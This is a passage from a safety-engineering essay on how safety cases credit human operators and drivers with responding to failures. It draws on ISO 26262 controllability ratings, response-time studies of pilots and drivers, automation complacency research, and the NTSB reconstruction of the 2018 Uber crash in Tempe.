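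Under ISO 26262, engineers also take the driver's response into account early, when they evaluate hazards. According to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020), they evaluate hazards as if the system had no internal safety mechanisms, such as a second sensor or an automatic shut-off. Including the driver at this stage is surprising because safety engineers normally rank human responses near the bottom of the list of controls.

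Controllability is also the easiest of the three ratings to change, which makes it the main way to influence the risk. Ellims and Monkhouse (2018), in *Agonising Over ASILS*, point out that the physics of a crash largely fixes its severity, and that engineers can count exposure but do little to change it. They found that the standard gives little guidance on building the evidence for a rating. It lists 14 examples of what a driver might do to avoid harm, and 12 of them are forms of staying on course or braking. *Deriving a representative variant* quotes a warning that the extra rigour demanded at higher levels can bias the ratings and make them inconsistent. A team can compare its ratings with the worked examples for steering, braking and other motion-control systems in SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023).

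Engineers can support a controllability claim with test data. Ellims and Monkhouse, who worked for a company that makes electric motors mounted inside the wheels, studied what happens when one motor fails and pulls the car to one side, much as a gust of wind does. They deliberately caused such faults in a test vehicle and estimated the drivers' reaction times in 89 runs. The times were generally under half a second, as expected of a reflex. They also checked how sharply the car turned against a limit that earlier research had found drivers could tolerate. Their claim was therefore about a particular disturbance of a known size, to which drivers already had a practised reaction. Ellims and Monkhouse were much less confident about responses that require thought, which may take a second or more.

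### What happens when the driver is not engaged

In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) at a US Department of Transportation laboratory in effect ran a removal test on a generic lane-centring system, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. They used an earlier edition of ISO 26262 and considered cars with Level 2 automation, in which the car controls both steering and speed while the driver is supposed to keep watching. Because of reports that drivers were misusing such systems, they rated each hazard twice, once for an engaged driver and once for a disengaged one.

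| Hazard | Driver engaged | Driver not engaged |
|---|---|---|
| Too little steering, so the car leaves its lane | B | D |
| Too much steering, so the car leaves its lane | D | D |
| Unexpected loss of lane centring | B | D |
| Poor handover between driver and system | B | D |
| Interference with other vehicle systems | B | D |

Four of the five ratings depend on an engaged driver. The exception is too much steering, the hazard closest to the fault in the lane-keeping car, which the researchers rated level D even with the driver engaged. A team that claims C1 for such a fault would have to explain how its car differs. A steering motor too weak to resist the driver might be a good answer.

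Even the level B ratings may be too lenient. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports a simulator study in which a Level 2 system reached its design limits in a bend, and all 32 drivers entered the oncoming lane. This was one demanding situation in a simulator, and the system had no electronic fault. But a driver faces much the same task when a fault leaves the car with too little steering. A C1 rating for this bend would mean that nearly everyone could cope.

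Monkhouse says controllability ratings assume a driver who is in full control of the vehicle, aware of the surroundings, and able to carry on if a failed system switches off. That assumption suited manual cars, whose controls have changed little in a century, and engineers could rate controllability from experience. Automation changes what the driver is doing when a system fails.

A safety argument for a driverless car can't take credit for a driver's response. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) notes that existing vehicle parts then have to meet stricter requirements than they were designed for. A manufacturer that reuses such a part in a driverless car has to find out whether the part's original rating assumed a driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes rating the vehicle's own fallback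 system in place of the driver. The evidence for each rating would include the type of fault, the driving conditions, the deadline, the time taken to detect the fault, and the success rate with its statistical uncertainty. A claim about a human driver should include much the same information.

### How the assumptions get lost

In a large project, one team may own the hazard analysis, another the displays and alarms, and a third the training. If the hazard analysts write only "crew responds", the display designers may never learn that a severity rating depends on one of their warnings, and so see no harm in making it quieter. Something like this happened at Boeing, which relied on pilots to deal with MCAS failures while asking the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from their manual.

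Assumptions also get lost between companies. In 2017, Monkhouse ran a workshop with 41 safety specialists and engineers, mostly from automotive suppliers and universities. It drew attention to how system makers make assumptions about the vehicle, while vehicle makers make assumptions about the road. Someone should reconcile these assumptions in the final safety case, but Monkhouse writes that the car industry does not typically do so, although aerospace has precedents.

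Some responses enter the argument without anyone choosing them. Cook, Simpson and colleagues, from the defence company BAE Systems, call this "residualization" in *Three laws good*. They describe designers who automate the manageable cases and leave the difficult ones to the operator. Testing control software against every combination of failed parts soon becomes very expensive, and handing control back to a person is often the cheapest alternative. After automation there are usually fewer operators, they are out of practice, and they get control back when things are hardest. Designers may overlook these changes when they reason that operators managed the vehicle before. The few hours left to the operator also contain the worst emergencies, so the human share of the risk may be large even though the automation is in charge nearly all the time.

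After the MAX accidents, GAMA wanted industry to develop a method for documenting, tracing and validating assumptions about flight crews. The record should cover how the crew recognises the failure, how long it takes to respond, and its workload, procedures and likely errors. It should also cover the training and knowledge the crew needs and the circumstances in which the failure may occur. Engineers should check each assumption alone and together with the other cockpit systems, including those the new design leaves unchanged. They should put more effort into tasks that are more critical or less familiar.

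A team can make its assumptions traceable by writing each one as a testable sentence, giving it a number and an owner, and linking it to the relevant hazard rating, alarm, procedure, training and evidence. Anyone who changes one of these then has to review the assumption. When Boeing made MCAS more powerful, engineers following such a link would have had to review the claim that pilots could cope.

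### Signs of a weak entry

A reviewer can spot many doubtful entries from signs that require little knowledge of the system. Several of these signs come from a list of common mistakes in assessing human failure, published by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

- "The operator will notice." The entry names no signal, so nobody can check that the failure produces one.
- "The driver intervenes promptly." Without a time in seconds, no trial could prove this wrong.
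- "An operator is on duty." HSE warns against assuming that an operator will always be present, spot the problem and act at once.
- "All staff have had training." The entry should say how the training prevents this accident. HSE adds that training is a poor remedy for slips, such as pressing the wrong button.
- "The manual tells the driver what to do." In the simulator study, 25 of the 32 drivers failed to override false emergency braking with the accelerator. The researchers had given 16 of the 32 the kind of information found in owners' manuals, so at least 9 of those 16 failed.
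- "Our operators are highly motivated." Motivated people make unintentional errors too.
- "Probability of operator error: 0.001." A precise figure with no source is on HSE's list, and such figures are usually low.

An argument may also rely on one person to respond to several hazards at once, which is harder to spot because each entry may look sound by itself. Sorting the testable sentences by person and by initiating fault reveals these cases. Suppose a power failure in a plant creates three hazards, and the operator needs 20 seconds to stop each one. If all three must be stopped within 30 seconds, every entry passes, but the operator has time to stop only one.

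## Comparing the time available with the time people need

When a claim gives a time in seconds, an analyst can check it by subtracting the time people need from the time available. If the result, called the margin, is negative, the claim fails. Engineers can usually work out the time available from the physics of the failure. The time people need is much harder to determine, because people differ and the same person may be quick one day and very slow the next.

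### What has to fit

The full condition is:

time available > signal + noticing + diagnosis + decision + action + system response + margin

| Term | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| Time available | A model or test of the failure, from its onset to the last moment at which a response still works |
| Signal | Measurements of how long the equipment takes to detect the fault and raise the alarm |
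| Noticing, diagnosis, decision | Trials with representative people who do not know what is coming |
| Action | Timed trials of the task itself, including any walking |
| System response | A model or test of how long the machine takes to obey |
| Margin | A judgement about how uncertain the other figures are |

It is easy to leave the machine's own delays out of the time needed. *Response Timing*, by Haworth, Feary and Mumaw, includes them for a warning that an airliner is flying too slowly on approach. They wrote it for an aviation working group after the Asiana Airlines crash at San Francisco in 2013, where the NTSB concluded that the low-speed warning came too late to be effective. They add up the time for the system to produce the alert, for the crew to recognise it and complete the procedure, for the equipment to change state, and for the aircraft to speed up and climb. Producing the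 alert may take less than a second, or many seconds if other alerts have priority. One propulsion expert estimated that large engines could need more than 30 seconds to reach full thrust. If the warning comes 11 seconds before impact, even an alert crew cannot make up for a delay that long.

Some of these delays overlap. A pilot can raise the landing gear while the engines are still speeding up, so adding the delays together may overstate the total. Haworth and colleagues therefore recommend a timeline that shows which steps can run in parallel. They also point to a method that plots the time crews spent on a procedure against the time they had on each flight. The time available also varies, since an aircraft close to the ground has less.

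Before comparing a response time with the time available, the analyst needs to know which events started and ended the measurement. In the invented lane-keeping car, the driver has to correct the steering within 4 seconds of the start of the fault. Suppose the pull on the wheel takes half a second to become strong enough to feel, and the car takes half a second to straighten after the driver turns the wheel. That leaves the driver 3 seconds to respond. If a trial timed drivers from the first noticeable pull to the turn of the wheel, the team should compare its results with 3 seconds rather than 4.

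### Times fixed by regulators

Regulators sometimes set a time in advance, so designers don't have to measure how long operators need to respond. Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expect a plant's automatic safety systems to cope with a serious fault for about 30 minutes without help from operators. Meeting this expectation means giving the systems enough capacity to last that long, for example enough cooling water.

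The 30-minute rule rests on the premise that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet know what is happening. The figure does not come from timing operators. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains that any measured time would hold only for one fault at one plant. Operators may still act during the 30 minutes, but the safety case must not depend on anything they do. They can start a safety system early or try to repair one that has failed, but they should not be able to switch off one that is responding correctly.

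In an invented example of the rule, a fault creates a need for extra cooling at minute 0, an alarm alerts the operators at minute 1, and a pump has to be running by minute 50.

- The analyst estimates that the operators will need 12 minutes to detect the problem, diagnose it and plan a response, so they are ready at minute 13.
- The safety case may not claim any action before minute 31, which is 30 minutes after the alarm.
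- Starting the pump takes 8 minutes, so it is running at minute 39, with 11 minutes to spare.

If the operators needed 40 minutes to diagnose the fault, the claim would start at minute 41 and the pump would be running at minute 49. That would still be in time, but with a margin of only one minute. ONR asks inspectors to consider whether the margin covers the uncertainty in the estimates, and one minute would hardly do so. The plan also fails if the control room has to send someone to start the pump by hand. After the 30 minutes, the analyst must add perhaps 3 minutes to pass on the instruction and 10 to walk there, so the pump starts at minute 52.

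The starting point can matter as much as the length of the period. ONR counts from when the operators receive an indication, while WENRA, an association of western European nuclear regulators, counts from the initiating event. If the alarm came 20 minutes after the event, operators would have only 10 of WENRA's 30 minutes left. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives as examples 30 minutes for control-room actions and 60 for work elsewhere in the plant, but the designer has to justify the times for each reactor.

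The British rule applies only to the faults that a plant is designed to withstand. When analysts estimate the probability of an accident, they use their best estimate of the operators' timing instead. Those responsible for an existing plant that cannot meet the rule may argue for an earlier operator action, if automation is not reasonably practicable and there is a margin for uncertainty. ONR also accepts that some tasks need far less time. For example, a crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls, faces only a few possible faults, and deals with all of them by stopping the crane.

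In the United States, the NRC relies more on demonstration than on a single fixed period. Under its review guidance for manual actions that back up a digital protection system, applicants should estimate the time available and the time required, then confirm the estimates with operators in a simulator. Reviewers look more closely when the gap between the two times is small, for example less than 30 minutes.

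UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive cars on motorways without the driver having to steer or watch the road. (The car in the invented example is less advanced, and its driver is supposed to be in charge throughout.) When an automated lane-keeping system needs the driver back, it issues a takeover request. If the driver does not respond, the car slows down in its lane with its hazard lights on, but it may not start doing so until at least 10 seconds after the request began. In 10 seconds, a car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h, the top speed allowed when the UN adopted the regulation in 2020, and about 360 metres at 130 km/h, which a later amendment allows.

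The regulation requires the car to keep driving for 10 seconds after a takeover request, and then to reach a safe state without the driver if necessary. It therefore does not rely on every driver taking over within 10 seconds. If the car or the system fails severely, the car may start slowing down at once, so a safety argument should not credit the driver with 10 seconds in those cases.

| Fixed time | When the clock starts | What protects people in the meantime |
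|---|---|---|
| 1 second to recognise the failure and up to 3 to react (FAA flight-test guidance) | At the failure | Nothing, unless the design limits the effects of the failure |
| About 30 minutes (British nuclear guidance) | When operators receive an indication | Automatic safety systems |
| 10 seconds (UN Regulation 157) | At the takeover request | The car keeps driving, then slows to a stop |

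The nuclear and automotive figures are requirements the machine must meet. When manufacturers used the flight-test figure as a design assumption, it became a prediction of how quickly pilots would respond, and so it needs supporting evidence. GAMA accepts that manufacturers may start from a standard time, but wants them to validate it for the failure in question, including the effect of surprise.

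### Pilots with a failing autopilot

The FAA had relevant evidence long before the MAX. In the 1990s, its guidance for small aeroplanes said that a failed autopilot must not put the aircraft into a dangerous state within 3 seconds of the pilot detecting the fault. Testers usually allowed 1 second for detecting an obvious fault, making a total of 4 seconds, the same as Boeing later used. *Automation in General Aviation* (Beringer and Harris, 1997) compared this assumption with the behaviour of ordinary private and professional pilots. It also repeated a suggestion that the 3 seconds came from a 1960s study of airline pilots at an Air Force base, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review later found no study that supported the times in the guidance for airliners.

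Each pilot flew alone for a little over an hour in a simulator set up as a Piper Malibu, a small propeller aircraft. The researchers told the pilots they were studying the use of autopilots in routine flying, then introduced four faults, 13 to 15 minutes apart. The first experiment had 29 pilots and the second had 24, some of whom had also taken part in the first. The table gives results for five of the eight faults, in seconds.

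| Fault | What the researchers timed | Median | Mean | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot rolls the aircraft at 6° per second | Autopilot disconnected | 8.5 | 16.5 | 107.1 |
| Autopilot rolls the aircraft at 12–15° per second | First response | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| | Autopilot disconnected | 3.1 | 7.3 | 42.8 |
| Trim runs away, nose-up | First action | 6.9 | 10.5 | 39.2 |
| | Circuit breaker pulled | 23.5 | 35.4 | 109.7 |
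| Trim runs away, nose-down | First action | 6.1 | 12.2 | Not given |
| | Circuit breaker pulled | 16.1 | 36.4 | 160.0 |
| Attitude indicator drifts | First diagnosis | 34.8 | 48.8 | 263.0 |

The nose-down trim fault resembles the MCAS failure in that a motor keeps pushing the nose down until the pilot stops it. About three-quarters of the 24 pilots acted within 10 seconds, but 13 of the 24 flew too fast or came so close to the ground that the researchers froze the simulator. If 18 pilots acted within 10 seconds, at least seven of them failed to recover, because only 11 of the 24 did. Most pilots began by disconnecting the autopilot, which did not fix the fault. They had to hold down a switch to interrupt the trim motor, and pull its circuit breaker to stop it permanently.

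A safety argument therefore has to specify which event ends the response. The time until a pilot first touches the controls is easy to measure, but the argument depends on the time until the aircraft is safe. Pilots may take even longer to understand the fault. When the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, began to drift, the autopilot followed it and banked the aircraft. Half the pilots had the wings level again within about 22 seconds, but the median time to a first diagnosis was 35 seconds. A claim that pilots can level the wings would need different evidence from a claim that they can identify the broken instrument.

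A slow failure can be more dangerous than a fast one. The fast roll could reach a bank of 60° in about 4 seconds, but pilots noticed it quickly and usually turned the control wheel against it, and the average maximum bank was 38°. When the indicator drifted, the aircraft rolled more slowly, but the average maximum bank was 48° because pilots took longer to notice.

Beringer and Harris suggested that allowing 9 seconds would cover 90% of their sample for the slower roll, but that is true only of the 18 pilots who disconnected the autopilot without trying anything else first. Across all 29 pilots, the median was 8.5 seconds, so 9 seconds covers little more than half. However, many of the slower pilots were holding the aircraft steady by hand, and only one recovery in the first experiment exceeded 60° of bank. Whether these pilots count as late depends on what they must do for the safety argument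 to hold.

These were general aviation pilots flying alone, so the numbers do not apply directly to an airline crew. The real autopilot disconnects itself when the trim runs away, but the researchers removed that feature from the simulated one to create a worst case.

### Drivers taking over from automation

Drivers show a similar spread. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people ride in a simulated self-driving car at 70 mph. From time to time the car asked them to take control, with no emergency and no deadline. Drivers who had been watching the system took a median of about 4.6 seconds, and those who had been reading took about 6.1. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

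The slowest of these drivers would have overrun the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157, and the car would have begun to slow down. They might have been faster in an emergency, since nobody had asked them to hurry, and a driver who puts down a magazine and checks the mirrors before taking the wheel is arguably doing it properly. Designers who want smooth handovers at motorway exits have to allow for such drivers. The study is less relevant to the invented lane-keeping fault, where the car issues no takeover request and the driver has 4 seconds.

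*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies to look for the causes of such differences. On average, drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent and when the request came as a sound or vibration, not just as a light. They took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet or doing something that needed their eyes. The spread of take-over times also tended to rise with the average, so a distraction that slows the typical driver tends to slow the slowest drivers by much more.

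A driver who has taken the wheel may not yet be driving well. *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering after the automation handed back control. The team may not need to count this period if the hazard only requires braking, but if the driver must steer round an obstacle at speed, a takeover time of 3 seconds is a poor guide to whether they will succeed.

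### Why an average is not enough

Response times cannot fall below a few tenths of a second but can be very long, so a graph of them has a hump on the left and a long tail on the right. In most rows of the autopilot table, the mean is well above the median. Analysts often describe such data with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve.

Suppose the team behind the lane-keeping car runs a trial and finds that the time from the start of the fault to a completed correction is lognormal, with a median of 3 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6. These values are illustrative. The mean is then:

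3 × e^(0.6² ÷ 2) ≈ 3.6 seconds

On average, drivers respond with 0.4 seconds to spare, and a hurried reader might pass the claim. To find out how many drivers are too late, the analyst works out how far 4 seconds lies above the median on the logarithmic scale:

(ln 4 − ln 3) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.48 standard deviations

About 32% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. So although the average driver is in time, nearly one in three is not.

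| Share of drivers who have responded | Time since the fault began |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 seconds |
| 68% | 4.0 seconds |
| 90% | 6.5 seconds |
| 95% | 8.0 seconds |
| 99% | 12.1 seconds |

If the fault occurred 1,000 times across all the cars sold, about 320 drivers would respond too late, and about 20 would still not have responded after 10 seconds.

The result also determines the controllability class. If each driver has one typical response time, only 68% can usually avoid harm, far below the 90% needed for C2. The fault therefore belongs in C3, which at motorway speed means level D, not the level B the team claimed. With the same spread, the median response time would have to fall to 1.9 seconds to justify C2 and to 1.0 second to justify C1. A reflex correction to a sudden tug on the wheel might be that quick, but a response probably would not be if the driver first has to work out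 what the car is doing.

Haworth and colleagues recommend that designers use the 95th percentile of measured crew times instead of the mean. After their first experiment, Beringer and Harris had proposed a waiting period long enough for at least 75% of pilots. Neither figure is right for every hazard, so the analyst has to choose the percentile that matches the safety claim. Allowing for the 95th percentile still leaves one person in 20 too late, which may be tolerable for a rare failure with mild effects but cannot support a claim that 99% of drivers will cope.

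Haworth and colleagues advise leaving wrong actions and missing responses out of the data when setting a minimum time, which makes sense because a quick mistake should not shorten the average. But the analyst then has to count people who never responded correctly as failures. Three pilots in Beringer and Harris's study never diagnosed a slow pitch fault, and the response times exclude them. If 10 drivers in a trial of 100 did nothing and the other 90 all responded within 4 seconds, the times alone would suggest that every driver responded within 4 seconds, when only 90% did.

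### What makes some responses so slow

Even experienced professionals respond much less reliably when an event surprises them. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested how 18 active Boeing 747 pilots responded to an aerodynamic stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off in a realistic simulator. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the events occurred as airlines rehearse them. When they occurred without warning and in unfamiliar circumstances, the responses were less appropriate and varied much more, and some pilots did not recognise what was happening. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that recognition and reaction times were substantially longer than those in FAA guidance even when the pilots expected the event.

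A weakness of the experiment is that the second pilot was working for the researchers and helped only when asked, whereas a real colleague might have spotted the problem or prompted the right action. The results are therefore better evidence about individual pilots than about crews. They still count against using a pilot's performance in scheduled training as evidence of what that pilot will do on an ordinary flight.

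Schroeder and colleagues (2014) found an even larger difference. They trained pilots to recover from stalls until all were proficient, and 73% used the correct procedure on their first attempt. Later, while the pilots were preparing for an event at 480 feet, a strong tailwind stalled the aircraft at 2,100 feet, and only 22% used the correct procedure. The pilots had all demonstrated the skill, but in a different setting and when they expected a stall.

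Startle is a reflex to something abrupt, such as a bang. It is related to surprise, which comes from a mismatch with what someone expected and can arise because something fails to happen. Martin and colleagues (2016) played pilots a fire bell and a loud bang just before they had to decide whether to land. About a third performed worse, and pilots with more flying hours did no better. In a laboratory study, Vlasak (1969) found that people were worse at mental subtraction for the first 30 seconds after a startle. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, warns that startled or surprised pilots can drop well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind. In a hazard like the MCAS failure, the impairment may last longer than the total time available to respond.

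Several alarms at once slow people down because the alerting system may hold back one warning while it gives another, and because people have to work out which problem to deal with first. ONR tells analysts to include time at the start for operators to finish what they are doing and make sense of the alarms. A response time measured in a trial with a single alarm is therefore too short for a fault that sets off four. People may also fail to hear an alarm. Two pilots in the first autopilot experiment never noticed the high-pitched warning tone, possibly because of hearing loss. In the second experiment, half the pilots had the tone, and there were seven failures with it and six without.

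Some delays are deliberate. Many of the pilots in the autopilot experiments left the system engaged while they tried to find out what was wrong. Beringer and Harris note that a pilot who owns the aircraft has a reason to do this, since a good description of the fault makes the repair cheaper. Some organisations also prefer their pilots to work with a mildly faulty autopilot instead of disconnecting it immediately. A louder alarm would do little to shorten these delays, because the pilots have already noticed the fault.

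People tend to need more time to respond when failures are rare. In the first autopilot experiment, pilots who had recently experienced an autopilot failure tended to respond sooner to three of the four faults. As equipment improves, fewer people will have had that experience. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, expect unexpected events to become rarer and more unlike one another as automation improves, and doubt that training and checklists can cover every case. A response time measured soon after training may therefore greatly underestimate the time needed by someone who first meets the failure years later. People may also stop watching a system that almost never fails, which adds a delay before they notice the failure.

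### Whether simulators give the right times

Most of this evidence comes from simulators, and a manufacturer could fairly object that pilots and drivers would respond faster in real vehicles. The simulator in the autopilot experiments did not move. Beringer and Harris acknowledged that pilots might have responded sooner if they had felt a sudden roll, but did not think motion would help much early in a trim fault, when the autopilot is still holding the nose steady, which hides the fault. People in a simulator also know they are in no danger, so they may be less inclined to hurry.

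Other features of experiments make people respond faster than they would in real life. Volunteers know someone is watching, and many suspect something will go wrong. A pilot who meets four autopilot faults in just over an hour is hardly surprised by the fourth. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner if they had already faced a takeover in the same experiment, but drivers on real roads may go years without one.

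Real flights provide only a limited check on response times, because researchers cannot safely create every failure in the air, and accidents are too few and too varied to give a distribution of response times. The available evidence, including the three MAX flights, does not support the shorter times. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also concluded from analyses of other accidents that pilots may take significantly longer to recognise a malfunction and respond than the flight-test guidance suggests.

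An analyst who does not know which way a simulator errs can check whether an error in either direction would change the conclusion. If real drivers of the lane-keeping car were 20% quicker than those in the trial, with a median of 2.4 seconds and the same log standard deviation, about 20% would still take longer than 4 seconds. If they were 20% slower, with a median of 3.6 seconds, about 43% would. Both results rule out the team's claim that 99% of drivers can cope, so the team does not need a better simulator to reject it.

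## Whether the person will be watching

In a real control room or on an ordinary road, automation may work for months before it fails. By then, the person who has to catch the failure may be looking at something else. Psychologists use the term "automation complacency" for this reduced monitoring of automation that usually works. It tends to grow as failures become rarer, so improving the automation can make its human backup less reliable.

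### Why reliable automation is hard to watch

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. If the controller uses more information than a person can, and uses it faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them. A good controller can also hide a fault by correcting for the fault's effects until it no longer can.

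Bainbridge doubted that people could keep watching for a failure, even one that would be easy to see. Citing experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but it is then unclear who will notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down readings does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that the same problems persisted, although the technology had become faster and more reliable.

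Better automation can still reduce the total risk, but by less than a careless calculation suggests. Suppose a system fails once in 1,000 hours and its operator misses 10% of the failures, so that harm follows once in 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the system ten times as reliable, and the operator, who now hardly ever sees a failure, misses 50% of them:

1/10,000 × 0.5 = 1/20,000

Harm is now half as frequent. An analyst who kept the old figure of 10% would claim one harmful event in 100,000 hours, which is a fifth of the actual rate.

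Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributed complacency to limited attention. They found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. People shift their attention to the manual tasks because these visibly go wrong if neglected, while checks on the automation nearly always find that all is well. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

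They gave much the same explanation for automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated output, or the absence of one, instead of checking other evidence. A person may miss a fault because no alarm sounded, or act on a false alarm that other instruments contradict.

Some researchers object to the word "complacency" because it suggests a fault of character. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that operators are complacent only if they check the automation less often than is optimal. Someone with other work to do should look at a very reliable system only occasionally, and will then miss some failures through no fault of their own. This makes the problem worse for a safety argument, because choosing more conscientious people would not remove it.

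### What the experiments found

Mackworth's work, published in 1948, grew out of concern that wartime radar operators were missing submarines. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one per second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each half-hour after that. Because they were still catching nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end, the decline does not establish Bainbridge's claim that sustained monitoring is impossible. However, a signal came every few minutes, far more often than a well-made machine fails dangerously.

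Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Volunteers steered and managed the fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automated system watched the engine gauges and corrected faults. When the system missed a fault, the volunteer had to step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Volunteers with the constant system caught about 33% of the faults it missed, while those with the changeable system caught about 82%. The complacency disappeared when volunteers had only the gauges to watch.

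Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick examined both kinds of automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The aid was usually right, and the researchers told the students that the gauges were always right. The aid failed to report six events. Students who had the aid responded to 59% of these events, while those with only the gauges responded to 97%. The aid also gave six wrong prompts, and on average the students followed 65% of them even though the gauges showed they were wrong.

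These students were not trained operators, and their mistakes had no real consequences. Later work has strengthened the general finding but shown that it depends on what the automation does. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, people did better while it worked and worse when it failed. The losses were greatest when the automation chose or carried out actions rather than only presenting information.

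*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, 2020) reports a study that did not find that trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. Operators in a control room work in teams, know their plant thoroughly and have procedures for much of what may happen, whereas a lone person supervising a car has none of this support.

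An analyst therefore cannot put the 33% or the 59% from these experiments straight into a fault tree. The figures show that a monitor's performance can fall by more than half for reasons unrelated to skill, and depends heavily on what else the person has to do. These estimates may also be too favourable. In the 1993 experiment, even the most reliable automation missed about one fault in eight, so the volunteers saw it fail repeatedly within a couple of hours.

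### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

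| Seconds before impact | Car | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Still looking down |
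| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in its lane, and plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for 1 second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Begins to steer left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

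The software could not predict where Herzberg was going because it discarded its record of her movements each time it reclassified her. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew people did this, since it trained operators to watch for it. The operator therefore had to handle a common case that the software did not, an example of what Cook and colleagues call residualization.

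Nothing blocked the view of Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and begin to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The evidence doesn't support a firmer conclusion. Even attentive drivers may not look beyond their lane in a bend, and the car left the bend only 3.9 seconds before impact. To stop in time, the operator had to start braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend. Uber also expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so an attentive operator would have had to spend part of that time judging whether the car was about to brake by itself.

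Vasquez, the operator, was looking at the bottom of the console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. If a hazard had appeared at a random moment in that time, there was about a one in three chance that Vasquez would have been looking away. Vasquez glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes, seven of them for at least 3 seconds. The longest glance of the trip lasted 26.5 seconds and happened on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash.

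Phone records showed a television programme streaming to the operator's account from 9:16 p.m. until just after the crash. Vasquez told investigators that the tablet used to communicate with the driving system had been the distraction, but the tablet's data showed no activity at the time. *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (NHPR, 2023) reports that Vasquez's lawyers later said instead that the programme was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat while Vasquez was reading work messages on a company phone.

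The NTSB called the distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. It could also be explained as misconduct, since Uber banned phone use and the streaming began before the car reached a public road. The two explanations are compatible, because people are more likely to break a rule about watching the road when watching it has never seemed necessary, and Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the car driving itself. Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year, even though it seldom reviewed its camera recordings and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. A safety argument has to cover the operators the company actually employs, including those who break the rules.

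About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control 3 seconds later. This suggests that an alarm might have worked better than relying on the operator to notice the hazard, and it supports Bainbridge's view that alarms should be used to detect rare events. But an alarm must leave enough time to respond, and the alert before the crash came 0.2 seconds before impact, which was too late for anyone.

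### How the operator became the last safeguard

Uber had removed or weakened several other protections before it came to depend on Vasquez. The Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking both switched off when Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo feared that their radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes might receive conflicting commands.

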